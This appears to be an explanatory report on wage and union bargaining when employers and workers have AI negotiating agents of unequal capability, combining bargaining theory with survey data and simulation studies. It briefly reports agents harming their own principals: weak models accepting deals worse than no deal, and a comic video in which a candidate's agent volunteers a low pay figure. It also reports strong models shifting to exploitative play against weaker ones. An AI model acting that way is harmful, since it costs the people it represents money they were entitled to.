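# Bargaining when only one side of a labor negotiation has capable AI agents

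## How pay and working terms are bargained, and where AI agents come in

In labor negotiation, employers and workers settle pay, hours and the other terms of work. A worker may discuss their own pay with an employer. A union and an employer may negotiate a contract that covers a whole workforce, or dispute whether one of them has broken an existing contract. People have long negotiated for themselves or paid lawyers, union officers and sports agents to do it for them. They can now hand part of the work to software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A negotiating agent is an AI system that makes, answers or accepts offers on someone's behalf. The person or organization it acts for is its principal, and the party on the other side is the counterpart.

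An employer may have a capable AI agent while the worker has a poor one or none. How much harm this could do depends partly on who represents each side and what happens if they don't reach an agreement. Both differ a good deal between a job offer, a union contract and a grievance.

### Who negotiates, and what happens when talks fail

In a job offer or a pay review, workers usually speak for themselves, opposite a recruiter or manager who has done it many times. Some employers post a wage and will not discuss it, but *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2026) surveyed 772 German firms and found that most were willing to bargain with individuals. In the US, only 30.4% of new hires negotiated their offers, according to figures from the job site ZipRecruiter reported by Fortune (2026). In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 28% of the workers who had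 asked for more received what they asked for, another 38% received part of it, and 35% got only the first offer. These figures may overstate the benefit of asking, because people who expect a yes are probably more likely to ask. Caldwell and colleagues also found that the gender wage gap was 3 percentage points higher at the German firms that set pay by individual bargaining.

If hiring talks fail, the applicant stays in their current job or keeps looking, and the employer turns to the next candidate. If a request for a raise fails, the salary normally stays the same.

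Unions represented 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2% of wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). In the private sector, only 5.9% of workers were union members. Individual bargaining is therefore the only kind available to most American workers.

When workers at a private company have chosen a union, federal law governs its negotiations with the employer, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces that law. Both sides must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith, which the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* describes as having an open mind and a sincere desire to reach agreement. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, the employer may not bypass the union and deal directly with the workers it represents. But neither side has to concede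 anything. If enough sincere effort produces no agreement, the employer may declare an impasse and impose its last offer. The union can contest that by filing a charge, and the NLRB then decides from the history of the talks whether the impasse was real. Once the notice period and the old contract have run out, the union may strike and the employer may lock workers out.

A dispute under an existing contract goes through a series of meetings. The worker and a union steward, a co-worker who handles complaints, first meet with the supervisor. If that doesn't settle the dispute, they put the grievance in writing, and it goes to higher managers and union officials, then to top company representatives and full-time union officers. If they can't resolve it, it can go to grievance arbitration, in which a neutral person makes a binding ruling on the claim that someone broke the contract. Bloomberg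 Law notes that the union, not the worker, decides whether to take a case that far. Virtually all union contracts provide for arbitration, according to *The Arbitration Program* (2026), a guide from the FMCS, the federal mediation service, which keeps a roster of about 1,000 private arbitrators. They apply the contract as it stands. Using arbitration to set the terms of a new contract is a separate procedure, which the American Arbitration Association's *Labor Arbitration Explained* calls interest arbitration.

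### What there is to divide

Suppose an employer would pay up to $90,000 to fill a job, and a worker would take it for as little as $70,000. The worker's minimum is called their reservation wage, and the $20,000 difference between the two figures is the surplus. Any salary in that range leaves both better off than no deal, and the negotiation determines how they split the surplus. Each extra dollar of salary moves a dollar of the surplus from the employer to the worker. At $75,000, the worker gains $5,000, a quarter of the surplus, and the employer gains the other $15,000.

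The limits come largely from each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose the worker would accept $70,000 because another firm has offered a similar job at that wage. If that firm raises its offer to $78,000, the worker's reservation wage rises with it and the surplus shrinks to $12,000. If a second good candidate would do the job for $80,000, the employer has no reason to pay the first one $90,000.

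Neither side normally knows the other's limit. A worker who insists on $95,000 may lose a job worth having, and one who accepts $72,000 won't learn that the employer would have paid $90,000. Good negotiators guess the other side's limit and hide their own. They also look for trades that enlarge the surplus. If working from home two days a week is worth $5,000 to the worker and costs the employer $1,000, adding it to the deal increases the surplus by $4,000.

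The same arithmetic applies to a union contract if the two figures are average pay per job. The employer would pay up to $90,000 to avoid a strike, and the members would accept as little as $70,000 to avoid striking. An employer that can lawfully impose its last offer at impasse has a better outside option than one that can't, and would concede less. In a grievance, the outside option is the arbitrator's ruling. If a worker claims $10,000 in back pay, the odds at a hearing are even, and the hearing would cost each side $1,000, then the union's side can expect to gain $4,000 from a hearing and the employer can expect to lose $6,000. Any settlement between those amounts would be better for both than a hearing. An agent that judged the odds better than its counterpart would have an advantage even if it were no more persuasive.

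### What a negotiating agent does

The principal writes instructions in ordinary language on what to aim for, what limit not to cross and what to give up first. The software passes these to the language model along with the conversation so far, and the model writes the next message, which may contain a question, an argument, an offer or an acceptance. The software then adds the counterpart's reply to the conversation and repeats the process until someone accepts or walks away. Separate code can check each figure against the principal's limit before the message goes out.

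Orbis's product page *Let the AI negotiate the offer, within your limits* describes an agent of this kind for employers. At the end of an AI-run job interview, the software negotiates pay up to a ceiling that the candidate never sees. It opens at the midpoint of the employer's public pay range, and afterwards the employer receives the agreed figure and a summary. In the running example, with a ceiling of $90,000 and an advertised range of $70,000 to $80,000, the agent would open at $75,000, and a candidate who accepted immediately would leave $15,000 of the surplus with the employer.

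Agents also make mistakes that few people would make for themselves. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal in 19.2% of negotiations. For the middle and top tiers, the rate was between zero and 0.6%. In the salary example, this would mean an agent accepting $65,000 for a worker who would rather walk away. In a viral video from October 2026, described in Scoop Upworthy's *Man realized his interviewer was an AI bot* (2026), an employer's AI recruiter gives a range of $85,000 to $95,000, and the job candidate's agent then volunteers that its principal would be comfortable around $60,000. The video is a comic one by a YouTube creator and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the failure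 is plausible because an agent can't defend a reservation wage it has never learned.

Even the companies that build these agents have not settled how much authority to give them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how agents should represent people in negotiations, including for better salary offers, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. One idea was for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's mission and the rules it must follow. The company was also weighing how often an agent should check in with the user during the talks and how suspicious it should be of other agents.

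### Three forms of the capability gap

A capability gap is a difference in bargaining ability between the two sides' agents, or between an agent and an unaided person. It comes in three forms, which call for different remedies.

The simplest case is an agent bargaining with an unaided person, as when a candidate meets the Orbis interviewer alone. The agent doesn't tire or feel awkward about naming a low figure, and it can use the same tactics on every applicant. The person may be bargaining for the first time in years, at the end of an interview they badly want to pass.

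If the worker also has an agent, the negotiation becomes a contest between a stronger agent and a weaker one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that models differ widely in negotiating skill. Colliander writes that in Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment with real goods, stronger models got better deals and the participants did not notice the difference. Liang and Xu found that more capable models created more total value, but the company that made a model was a better predictor of who captured the surplus than the model's capability rank. The highest-ranked model would therefore not necessarily get a worker the most money.

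Two equally capable agents can also have unequal data. Suppose both sides run the same model, but the employer's copy can look up what fifty earlier candidates accepted for the job. Most of them settled near $72,000, so the employer's copy can estimate that the lowest pay this worker would accept is somewhere close to $70,000. The worker's copy has only the pay range for jobs with this title, $65,000 to $100,000, which is little help in estimating what this employer would pay. Publishing the employer's pay data would help the worker much more than upgrading the worker's model.

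### Why the employer is likelier to be ahead

An employer that hires hundreds of people a year can spread the cost of a good agent over all of them, compare the results of different opening offers, and adjust, while a worker changes jobs every few years and sees one result each time. The employer also has better data. It knows what it pays other people in the same job, how employees have performed and what commercial salary surveys show, while workers rely on ChatGPT, social media and sites such as Glassdoor, according to Fortune (2025). The employer usually chooses the channel too, and if it conducts interviews through its own software, the applicant can negotiate only there.

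The opposite outcome is also plausible, because general-purpose chatbots are cheap and most workers can get access to good ones. Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings, according to OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026). In OpenAI's own test, almost all of GPT-5.4's numerical estimates were very close to official median wages for occupations, nationally and by metropolitan area. Tom McMullen, a consultant quoted in Korn Ferry's *Becoming Your Own Expert on Pay* (2026), says that what was once insider knowledge is now "accessible in seconds."

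A worker can learn from a median wage whether $75,000 is normal for the occupation, but not whether this employer would go to $90,000. Still, AI agents may most help people who would otherwise not have bargained at all. In a Pew Research Center survey, 38% of the workers who had not asked for higher pay said they didn't feel comfortable asking. Software that drafts the request, or makes it for them, could help these workers even if it were a mediocre negotiator. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studies negotiations between AI agents, told the Financial Times that powerful models could bring negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that gaps will widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

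### How far agents are in use in late 2026

Most AI use in pay and labor relations so far is for advice, drafting and analysis, and people still make the offers. Allwork.Space's *New Harris Poll And Ruth AI Study* (July 2026) reported on a survey of 2,131 American adults that the Harris Poll conducted with Ruth AI, a company that sells AI career advice. One in three had already asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate, as HR Dive reported, and 47% would let AI handle pay negotiations for them. The 47% figure measures willingness rather than use, and the poll's sponsor benefits from a high number. OpenAI's 3 million daily messages also do not amount to 3 million negotiations. Among those OpenAI classified as wage benchmarking, 26% asked for pay calculations and 18% were about running a business.

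Employers use AI less in setting pay and bargaining than their advantages would suggest. HRO Today reports that Korn Ferry found 74% of organizations use AI in their pay and benefits strategy, though mostly for basic administrative tasks. Pave (2026), a vendor of compensation software, reported that only 11.8% of organizations with a written pay philosophy use AI for pay recommendations. In *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises management in union matters on tools that compare contracts and draft proposals, and expects people to keep doing the negotiating.

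Recruiting software comes closest to bargaining. *Multi-Agent AI For Talent Acquisition Arrives* (Bersin, 2026) describes agents sold by Eightfold, Paradox and other vendors that answer candidates' questions about pay, hours and benefits. Answering these questions is not the same as making an offer, and *Top 9 AI Agents for Recruiting To Boost Your Company’s Hiring Process*, a guide from AIHR, which trains personnel staff, still lists offer negotiation among the tasks that people do better. The Orbis agent is sold as able to negotiate, but its product page doesn't show that any employer uses the feature. Some gig platforms set pay by algorithm, without negotiating.

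Agents that close deals are better established in purchasing. Walmart uses a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate terms with smaller suppliers. The chatbot began with a pilot in Canada, now runs in several countries and has closed most of the negotiations it handles, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. This resembles hiring in that a large buyer with an agent faces many small sellers, but a supplier can sell to several customers at once, while most workers depend on one job.

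## What bargaining theory predicts when one side is more capable

Economic models of how two parties split a surplus long predate AI agents and have no term for intelligence. They can still show which advantages change the wage, by how much, and which have no effect.

### Nash's split and what it leaves out

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave bargaining theory its standard solution and listed negotiation between an employer and a union as one application. Nash worked out what two rational, fully informed parties should expect to agree on, without modeling the talks themselves. He required that no other deal be better for both parties, that removing deals they wouldn't have chosen anyway not change the outcome, and that the parties gain equally if their positions are mirror images. He proved that only one agreement meets these conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two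 sides' gains.

In the running example, the job is worth $90,000 and the reservation wage is $70,000, so the product is (w − $70,000) × ($90,000 − w), where w is the wage. It is largest when w is $80,000, which splits the $20,000 surplus evenly.

The split is even because Nash assumed that the parties were "equal in bargaining skill." Later economists relaxed this by giving the two gains different weights, so that the agreement maximizes (w − r)^b × (v − w)^(1 − b). Here v is the most the employer would pay, r is the reservation wage and b is a number between 0 and 1. The solution is

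w = r + b(v − r)

and b is simply the worker's share of the surplus. With b at a quarter, the wage is $75,000.

b gives the size of a bargaining advantage but not its cause, so it doesn't measure how good the worker's agent is. A worker who settles for $75,000 may have a poor agent, overdue rent, or a wrong idea of the employer's limit, and b is a quarter in every case. Schelling (1956) objected in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the advantage goes to the skillful only if "skillful" is defined as winning. Fear of losing the job can also lower the worker's share. Nash measured gains in satisfaction rather than dollars, and if the worker's satisfaction rises only with the square root of the dollar gain, the wage in his model falls to $76,667, even though the two sides are equally skilled.

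An agent can also raise pay without changing b. If b stays at a quarter and the agent finds a rival offer that raises r to $78,000, the formula gives $81,000. Doubling b to a half with no rival offer would give only $80,000.

Predicting the effect of a better agent requires replacing b with its causes. AI could plausibly affect five of them: the cost of delay, information about the counterpart, the power to commit, the number of talks a side can run at once, and calculation.

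### Patience and the cost of another round

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modeled bargaining as a series of turns. One side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it, which ends the talks, or makes its own offer one round later. The rounds can continue without limit. Delay hurts both sides, and a discount factor measures how much. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar gained one round from now is worth 90 cents today.

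Let the employer propose first, with discount factor d1, and let the worker's factor be d2. Call x the share of the surplus that the employer gets when the employer proposes, and y the share that the worker gets when the worker proposes. A worker who refuses can get y one round later, which is worth d2 × y now. The employer therefore offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − d2 × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1 × x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

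x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. The worker accepts the first offer because both sides can predict what would happen if the worker refused.

With both discount factors at 0.9, the employer keeps 52.6% of the $20,000 surplus, slightly more than half because it makes the first offer, and the wage is about $79,474. If the employer's factor rises to 0.98 and the worker's stays at 0.9, the employer keeps 84.7% and the wage drops to about $73,051. Making the first offer would then raise the worker's wage by only $339. If the worker instead became as patient as the employer, with a factor of 0.98, the wage would rise far more, to about $79,899.

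We can interpret b in terms of each side's patience. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that as the time between offers shrinks, the worker's share approaches the employer's rate of impatience divided by the sum of both rates. A worker five times as impatient as the employer gets a sixth of the surplus, or a wage of $73,333. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid less and experienced traders captured more of the surplus.

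A few days of emails is too short a time for money to lose a tenth of its value. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) offered a second reason to settle, the risk that talks will break down. If each refusal has a one-in-ten chance of ending the talks, the effect is much the same as a discount factor of 0.9. This explanation fits hiring better, because the employer may freeze its budget or another candidate may accept the job. Both sides face the same risk of breakdown, so it produces unequal shares only if one side has more to fear from it.

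An agent can't make its principal patient in this sense, because a worker's rent is still due on Friday whoever writes the messages. But an agent does reduce the time and stress of each further round, and Rubinstein also solved a version in which every round costs each side a fixed amount. In that version, the side that proposes first takes the entire surplus if its cost is lower than the other side's. If its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost. For example, if a round costs the employer $1 in software and the worker an evening worth $100, the employer proposes $70,000 and the worker can do no better. If the worker has an agent that costs 50 cents a round, the same employer has to offer $89,999.50. No real negotiation would be decided by a 50-cent difference, but the model suggests that a cheap, mediocre agent could protect a worker from being worn down about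 as well as an expensive one.

A rival offer also has a different value in Rubinstein's model. In Nash's formula, any improvement in r raises the wage. But the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues shows that if a party can leave the negotiation only after hearing and refusing an offer, an outside option matters only when it beats what the party would get by staying. Suppose the worker has a $70,000 job, would bargain the new employer to $80,000, and then receives a rival offer of $78,000. The wage stays at $80,000 because the employer knows the worker won't leave for less. A rival offer of $84,000 raises the wage to $84,000 and no further. An agent that collects rival offers would therefore gain nothing from most of them.

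### Predicting the reservation wage

So far both sides have known each other's limits. Suppose instead that the employer knows only that applicants' reservation wages are spread evenly from $60,000 to $80,000, and makes each applicant a single, non-negotiable offer. Filling the job is worth $90,000 to the employer. At an offer of w, the share of applicants who accept is (w − 60,000)/20,000, and the employer gains 90,000 − w from each of them. The employer's average gain per applicant is the product of the two, which is largest at an offer of $75,000, where it equals $11,250. Three quarters of applicants accept that offer and gain $7,500 on average, so worker surplus averages $5,625 across all applicants. Total surplus averages $16,875 per applicant.

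If the employer then gets software that predicts each applicant's reservation wage perfectly, it can offer exactly that wage, or a dollar more, and hire everyone. Total surplus rises to $20,000 because the quarter of applicants who used to refuse now take jobs that are worth more than they cost to fill. Worker surplus falls to zero. The employer gains $8,750, of which $3,125 is new value and $5,625 used to go to workers.

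Real software would fall between these cases. The table also includes an employer that can tell only which half or quarter of the range an applicant is in.

| What the employer knows | Offers | Share hired | Employer surplus | Worker surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | $75,000 | 75% | $11,250 | $5,625 | $16,875 |
| Which half | $70,000 or $80,000 | 100% | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
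| Which quarter | $65,000, $70,000, $75,000 or $80,000 | 100% | $17,500 | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| The exact figure | The reservation wage | 100% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Even a crude prediction saves every job, and it costs workers only $625 on average. But offers to applicants in the lower half, who would have accepted the least, fall from $75,000 to $70,000, while offers to those in the upper half rise to $80,000. Any further improvement in prediction creates no new jobs and only moves money to the employer.

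Predicting the worker's reservation wage lowers the wage this much only because the employer can refuse counteroffers. If a worker with a reservation wage of $70,000 can make counteroffers, and both discount factors are 0.9, the wage goes back up to $79,474, even though the employer knows the worker's limit exactly. That is more than the employer offered when it didn't know the limit. A worker who knew the most the employer would pay and could make the only offer would get that maximum, $90,000.

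Employment also differs from a one-time sale because the worker can later leave. Someone hired at exactly their reservation wage has no reason to stay when they get a better offer, and replacing people is expensive. Even an employer with perfect information might therefore pay more than the reservation wage.

### Private information, failed deals and strikes

The ignorant employer in the table lost a quarter of its applicants by choice, since it could have hired all of them at any fixed wage between $80,000 and $90,000. When both sides hide their limits, there may be no fixed wage at which everyone is hired.

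Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own price limit and regard the other's as an independent random draw. Any limit within each side's range is possible, the ranges overlap, and each side acts only to maximize its expected gain. The paper proves that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's, unless it forces someone to take part at an expected loss or an outsider pays a subsidy.

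Suppose that the worker's reservation wage and the job's value to the employer are each spread evenly between $60,000 and $100,000. Both sides name a figure simultaneously. If the employer's bid is at least as high as the worker's ask, the salary is the midpoint between them; otherwise there is no deal. A worker with a reservation wage of $70,000 does best to ask for $76,667, and an employer that values the job at $90,000 does best to bid $83,333, so they settle on $80,000. If the job is worth only $78,000 to the employer, its best bid is $75,333. That is below the worker's ask, so there is no deal, although one could have produced a surplus of $8,000.

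Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better than this one when the two sides' possible values are spread evenly over the same range. A deal happens only when the surplus is at least $10,000. This prevents 44% of the worthwhile deals, but they are the smaller ones, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gain. Guaranteeing every worthwhile deal would require an outside subsidy averaging $6,667 per pair.

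The theorem has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that full efficiency is sometimes possible if how much people value the thing traded depends on how much money they have. Myerson and Satterthwaite had assumed it does not. A posted wage is a cruder solution that neither side can change by bluffing. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the typical seller's cost is below the typical buyer's value. In the example, a fixed wage of $80,000 would capture 75% of the possible gains.

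The theorem assumes that each side's limit is private, and that assumption fails even if only one side can predict the other's limit. An employer that knows the least a worker will accept and makes a final offer will close every deal that produces a surplus, and keep the whole surplus. The capability gap can therefore make bargaining more efficient while leaving the worker with none of the gain.

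The economist John Hicks recognized in the 1930s that a strike is hard to explain if both sides are rational. If they could foresee the contract that would end it, they could sign that contract on the first day and avoid losing wages and output. John Kennan and Robert Wilson later studied how private information could lead to strikes. An employer that says it can't afford a raise may be bluffing, and enduring a strike is more convincing than talk because a strike costs a profitable firm more than a struggling one.

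Suppose a union's members would work for $70,000, and the employer can pay at most either $90,000 or $76,000 per job, with even odds, but the union doesn't know which. If the employer refuses the union's first demand, a strike uses up a fifth of the surplus before the union makes a second demand. The union could ask for $76,000 and be sure of a $6,000 gain, but it does better on average by asking for $78,500. An employer that can pay $90,000 accepts, because it keeps $11,500 now, compared with the $11,200 it would get by going through a strike and then paying $76,000. An employer that can pay only $76,000 refuses, and after the strike the union asks it for $76,000. The union's expected gain is $6,650, and there is a strike half the time.

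Better prediction can shorten a strike only if the side whose uncertainty is causing the strike has it. If the union had an agent that could estimate the employer's finances accurately, the union would ask the struggling firm for $76,000 on the first day. There would be no strike, though the union would demand much more from the profitable firm. An agent on the employer's side would not help here, because the employer already knows its own finances. It would help if the employer were unsure how long the union's members could hold out.

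The same is true of grievances. In the earlier dispute over $10,000 in back pay, an employer that correctly puts the union's chances at 50% won't pay more than $6,000 to settle. If the union puts its chances at 80%, it expects to gain $7,000 from the hearing and won't settle for less. Unless the union comes to believe the employer's estimate, they go to arbitration, however good the employer's software is.

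Delay can also occur without private information. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties choose how to act toward each other while they disagree, much as a union can strike or keep working under the old contract. They found that many outcomes were possible, including some with delay, even when both sides were rational and fully informed. Binmore and colleagues also acknowledged in their 1989 survey that a satisfactory theory of delay "remains elusive." The claim that AI will shorten strikes is reasonable, but it rests on only one of the theories of why strikes happen.

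### Commitment through an inflexible agent

A more capable agent doesn't always get a better deal. Schelling argued that being unable to give way can be an advantage in bargaining. His example is a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can then accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and the buyer doesn't have to bluff.

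An agent can serve the same purpose. Schelling considered a buyer's agent who is authorized to pay at most $16,000 and whose board of directors can't meet again for months. In pay talks, the employer could use software that won't offer more than $72,000 and that no recruiter can override. However well a worker with a reservation wage of $70,000 argues, they still have to choose between a $2,000 gain and nothing. A better agent on the worker's side would only see sooner that accepting $72,000 is the best option. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd later extended the idea to incentives. The owner of a firm can gain by paying a manager partly for sales rather than profit, because rivals who know about the contract expect a more aggressive competitor and hold back.

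Setting a limit in software works as a bargaining tactic only if the counterpart knows about the limit and believes it will hold, and most software makes both difficult. The candidate can't see the settings, and the employer can change them in a minute. A recruiter could say "The system won't let me" whether or not it was true. An employer that published its rule and never broke it would be more believable. Schelling noted in 1956 that a party engaged in many negotiations can stake its reputation on each one, since conceding in one would weaken its position in the others. His example was a union dealing with many plants. In hiring, the employer is usually the side that can point to other negotiations.

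Workers can use commitment too. Schelling described union officials who stir up their members before wage talks until they could not persuade them to accept a lower figure even if they wanted to. An individual could instruct an agent to refuse anything under $88,000 and then become unreachable, but an employer with another good candidate would move on. If the worker's agent can't go below $88,000 and the employer's can't go above $72,000, the worker and the employer both lose a $20,000 surplus that two ordinary people might have split.

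Skill regains some value when a commitment has gaps. Schelling suggests showing opponents that a concession is consistent with what they have already said. An agent that can't get a $72,000 salary cap raised may notice that the cap doesn't cover a signing bonus. Language models are probably good at such arguments, which work best against a counterpart that wants to make the deal and needs an excuse.

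### Talks with several candidates at once

Software can talk with hundreds of candidates in a day, while a recruiter can talk seriously with only a few. Whether this lowers pay depends on how the conversations are linked. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues compares several ways one seller can bargain with two buyers, and the results also apply to one employer with two candidates.

Suppose a job is worth $90,000 to an employer with either of two candidates, and the first candidate's reservation wage is $70,000 and the second's is $74,000. If the employer bargains with one at a time and can switch when its turn comes to make an offer, the first candidate gets about $80,000, the same as if there were no second candidate. Threatening to switch doesn't lower the wage, because the second candidate would bargain too and leave the employer with less. If both candidates hear the employer's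 offer and answer at the same time, they undercut each other until the second drops out, and the first gets the job at about $74,000. An employer could use software to turn separate interviews into something close to this auction, but that would lower the wage only if the second candidate's reservation wage were below about $80,000.

In the same model, a worker gains by having two employers bid at the same time. If one would pay up to $90,000 and the other up to $86,000, the worker gets about $86,000 rather than $80,000. Arranging this bidding may be among the most valuable things a worker's agent could do, if employers will deal with the agent.

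An agent that sends more applications would help a worker less if every worker had one. In a market model by Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, which the survey describes, searchers and openings meet at random, and the worker's share approaches the number of employers divided by the total number of employers and workers. With three job seekers for each opening, that is a quarter, or $75,000 in the running example. If agents sent ten times as many applications for everyone, the numbers of employers and workers would not change, so the worker's share would stay the same.

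### Calculation, and bargainers who make mistakes

All these models assume that both sides calculate perfectly, so an agent would gain nothing from being able to think further ahead than its counterpart. Better calculation alone helps only when the other side makes mistakes, such as accepting a bad first offer or missing a trade that would help both sides. Some of the models' results hold up better than others when such mistakes occur.

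Rubinstein's formula is the most fragile. It requires each side to follow a long chain of reasoning and trust the other to do the same. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the two players different discount factors, found that learning, fairness and rationality all affected the outcome, and that players tended to refuse lopsided offers. Even for perfect reasoners, the result depends on money being finely divisible. Binmore and his coauthors point out that if two patient players can split a dollar only into whole cents, any split can be an equilibrium. Salaries usually move in steps of $1,000, a twentieth of the surplus in the running example, so two sides with discount factors above 0.95 could settle anywhere in the range. The prediction that the more patient side does better is more believable than the figure of $73,051.

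Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on efficient bargaining can fail when agents are honest, since two agents that truthfully reported the worst terms they would accept would close every worthwhile deal. The theorem applies because each could gain by misreporting those terms, and if only one is shrewd enough to do so, the honest one gets a worse deal. Committing to a final offer also works only if the other agent understands the offer. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) found that an early Gemini model behaved roughly like the players in bargaining theory under full information, but Bergemann and colleagues found that even strong language models sometimes accepted deals that left them worse off.

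The prediction result requires the least rationality, because it assumes only that each applicant refuses offers below some figure. That figure may come from pride or habit as easily as from a careful look at other jobs. If people turn down any offer that leaves them less than $3,000 better off, an employer that can predict this will pay them $3,000 above their reservation wage and keep the rest of the surplus. A large employer has enough records of past acceptances and refusals to train software to make these predictions, even without data on why people refused.

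## Simulated contests between AI agents of unequal strength

In a simulated negotiation, researchers can give one side a stronger model, keep everything else the same, and see how the split of the gains changes. They can also repeat the negotiation hundreds of times, which isn't possible with a real employer and union. Most of these experiments involve buyers and sellers rather than employers and workers. Workers sell their labor, so the seller's results are the closer guide to their position, but the roles don't match exactly.

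### What a stronger model is worth

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to estimate. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

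Stronger models generally got better prices as both buyer and seller. To measure the gap, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and examined 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the buyer averaged 6% off the retail price. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer's agent, the discount fell to 3% and the buyer paid about 2% more. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller's agent, the discount rose to 17% and the seller's revenue fell by 14%. With two small Qwen models as the seller's agent, revenue fell by 7% to 8%. The seller's profit after paying the wholesale cost would have fallen by a larger percentage than revenue.

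Zhu and colleagues ran a contest among six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. Models from one family differ less in their training than models from different families, so this is good evidence that capability itself affects the price.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved it by only 2.6. The seller also had the advantage of a published price, which the buyer had to argue down. In hiring, the employer usually publishes the pay range, so the employer's agent may be the one with that advantage. The results therefore may not mean that a worker,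 as the seller of labor, has more to lose from a weak agent than an employer does.

In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, the two agents negotiated a quantity and a total payment without a list price, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini in 480 of the negotiations. As the seller, GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini in the same role. GPT-5.2 also earned more than GPT-5-mini as the buyer, and the shares of surplus imply a dollar gap of about the same size.

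Liang and Xu also paired each model with itself, so their results show what happens when only one side upgrades. The table applies the seller's share in each pairing to the running example, where a worker would accept $70,000 and the surplus is $20,000.

| Worker's agent (seller) | Employer's agent (buyer) | Seller's share of surplus | Wage at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | $81,620 |
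| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | $79,540 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | $82,420 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | $82,960 |

If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and only the employer upgrades to GPT-5.2, the wage falls by $2,080. If the worker then upgrades too, it rises by $2,880. But the employer gains only $540 by upgrading if the worker already has GPT-5.2. In these pairings, the worker gained more from a strong agent when the employer already had one.

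The differences between the rows are modest, at most 17 points of the surplus, but they are more informative than the wages themselves. The wages aren't a forecast, because another company's models would give different figures. Even when the two sides were evenly matched, OpenAI's models favored the seller and Alibaba's favored the buyer.

### Larger gains and less equal shares

A stronger agent could take a larger share and still leave its counterpart better off if it found trades that enlarged the surplus. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. In each game, the agents either divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or had to agree on how to fund shared projects (participatory budgeting). The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, where people vote on which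 of two chatbots gave the better answer.

More capable models increased the total gain but also extracted more from weaker counterparts. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred among current leading models, so it can also affect people whose software is up to date. The researchers conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that both sides end up at least as well off.

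In the contests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the stronger model added almost nothing to the total surplus. Mixed pairs achieved 96.8% of the possible surplus and matched pairs 96.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's gain therefore came out of its counterpart's share.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that letting a weaker model reason for longer before each message didn't reliably help, so a worker with a weaker model may not be able to make up for it this way. Similarly, when Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned, more reasoning made the talks shorter but didn't change the split.

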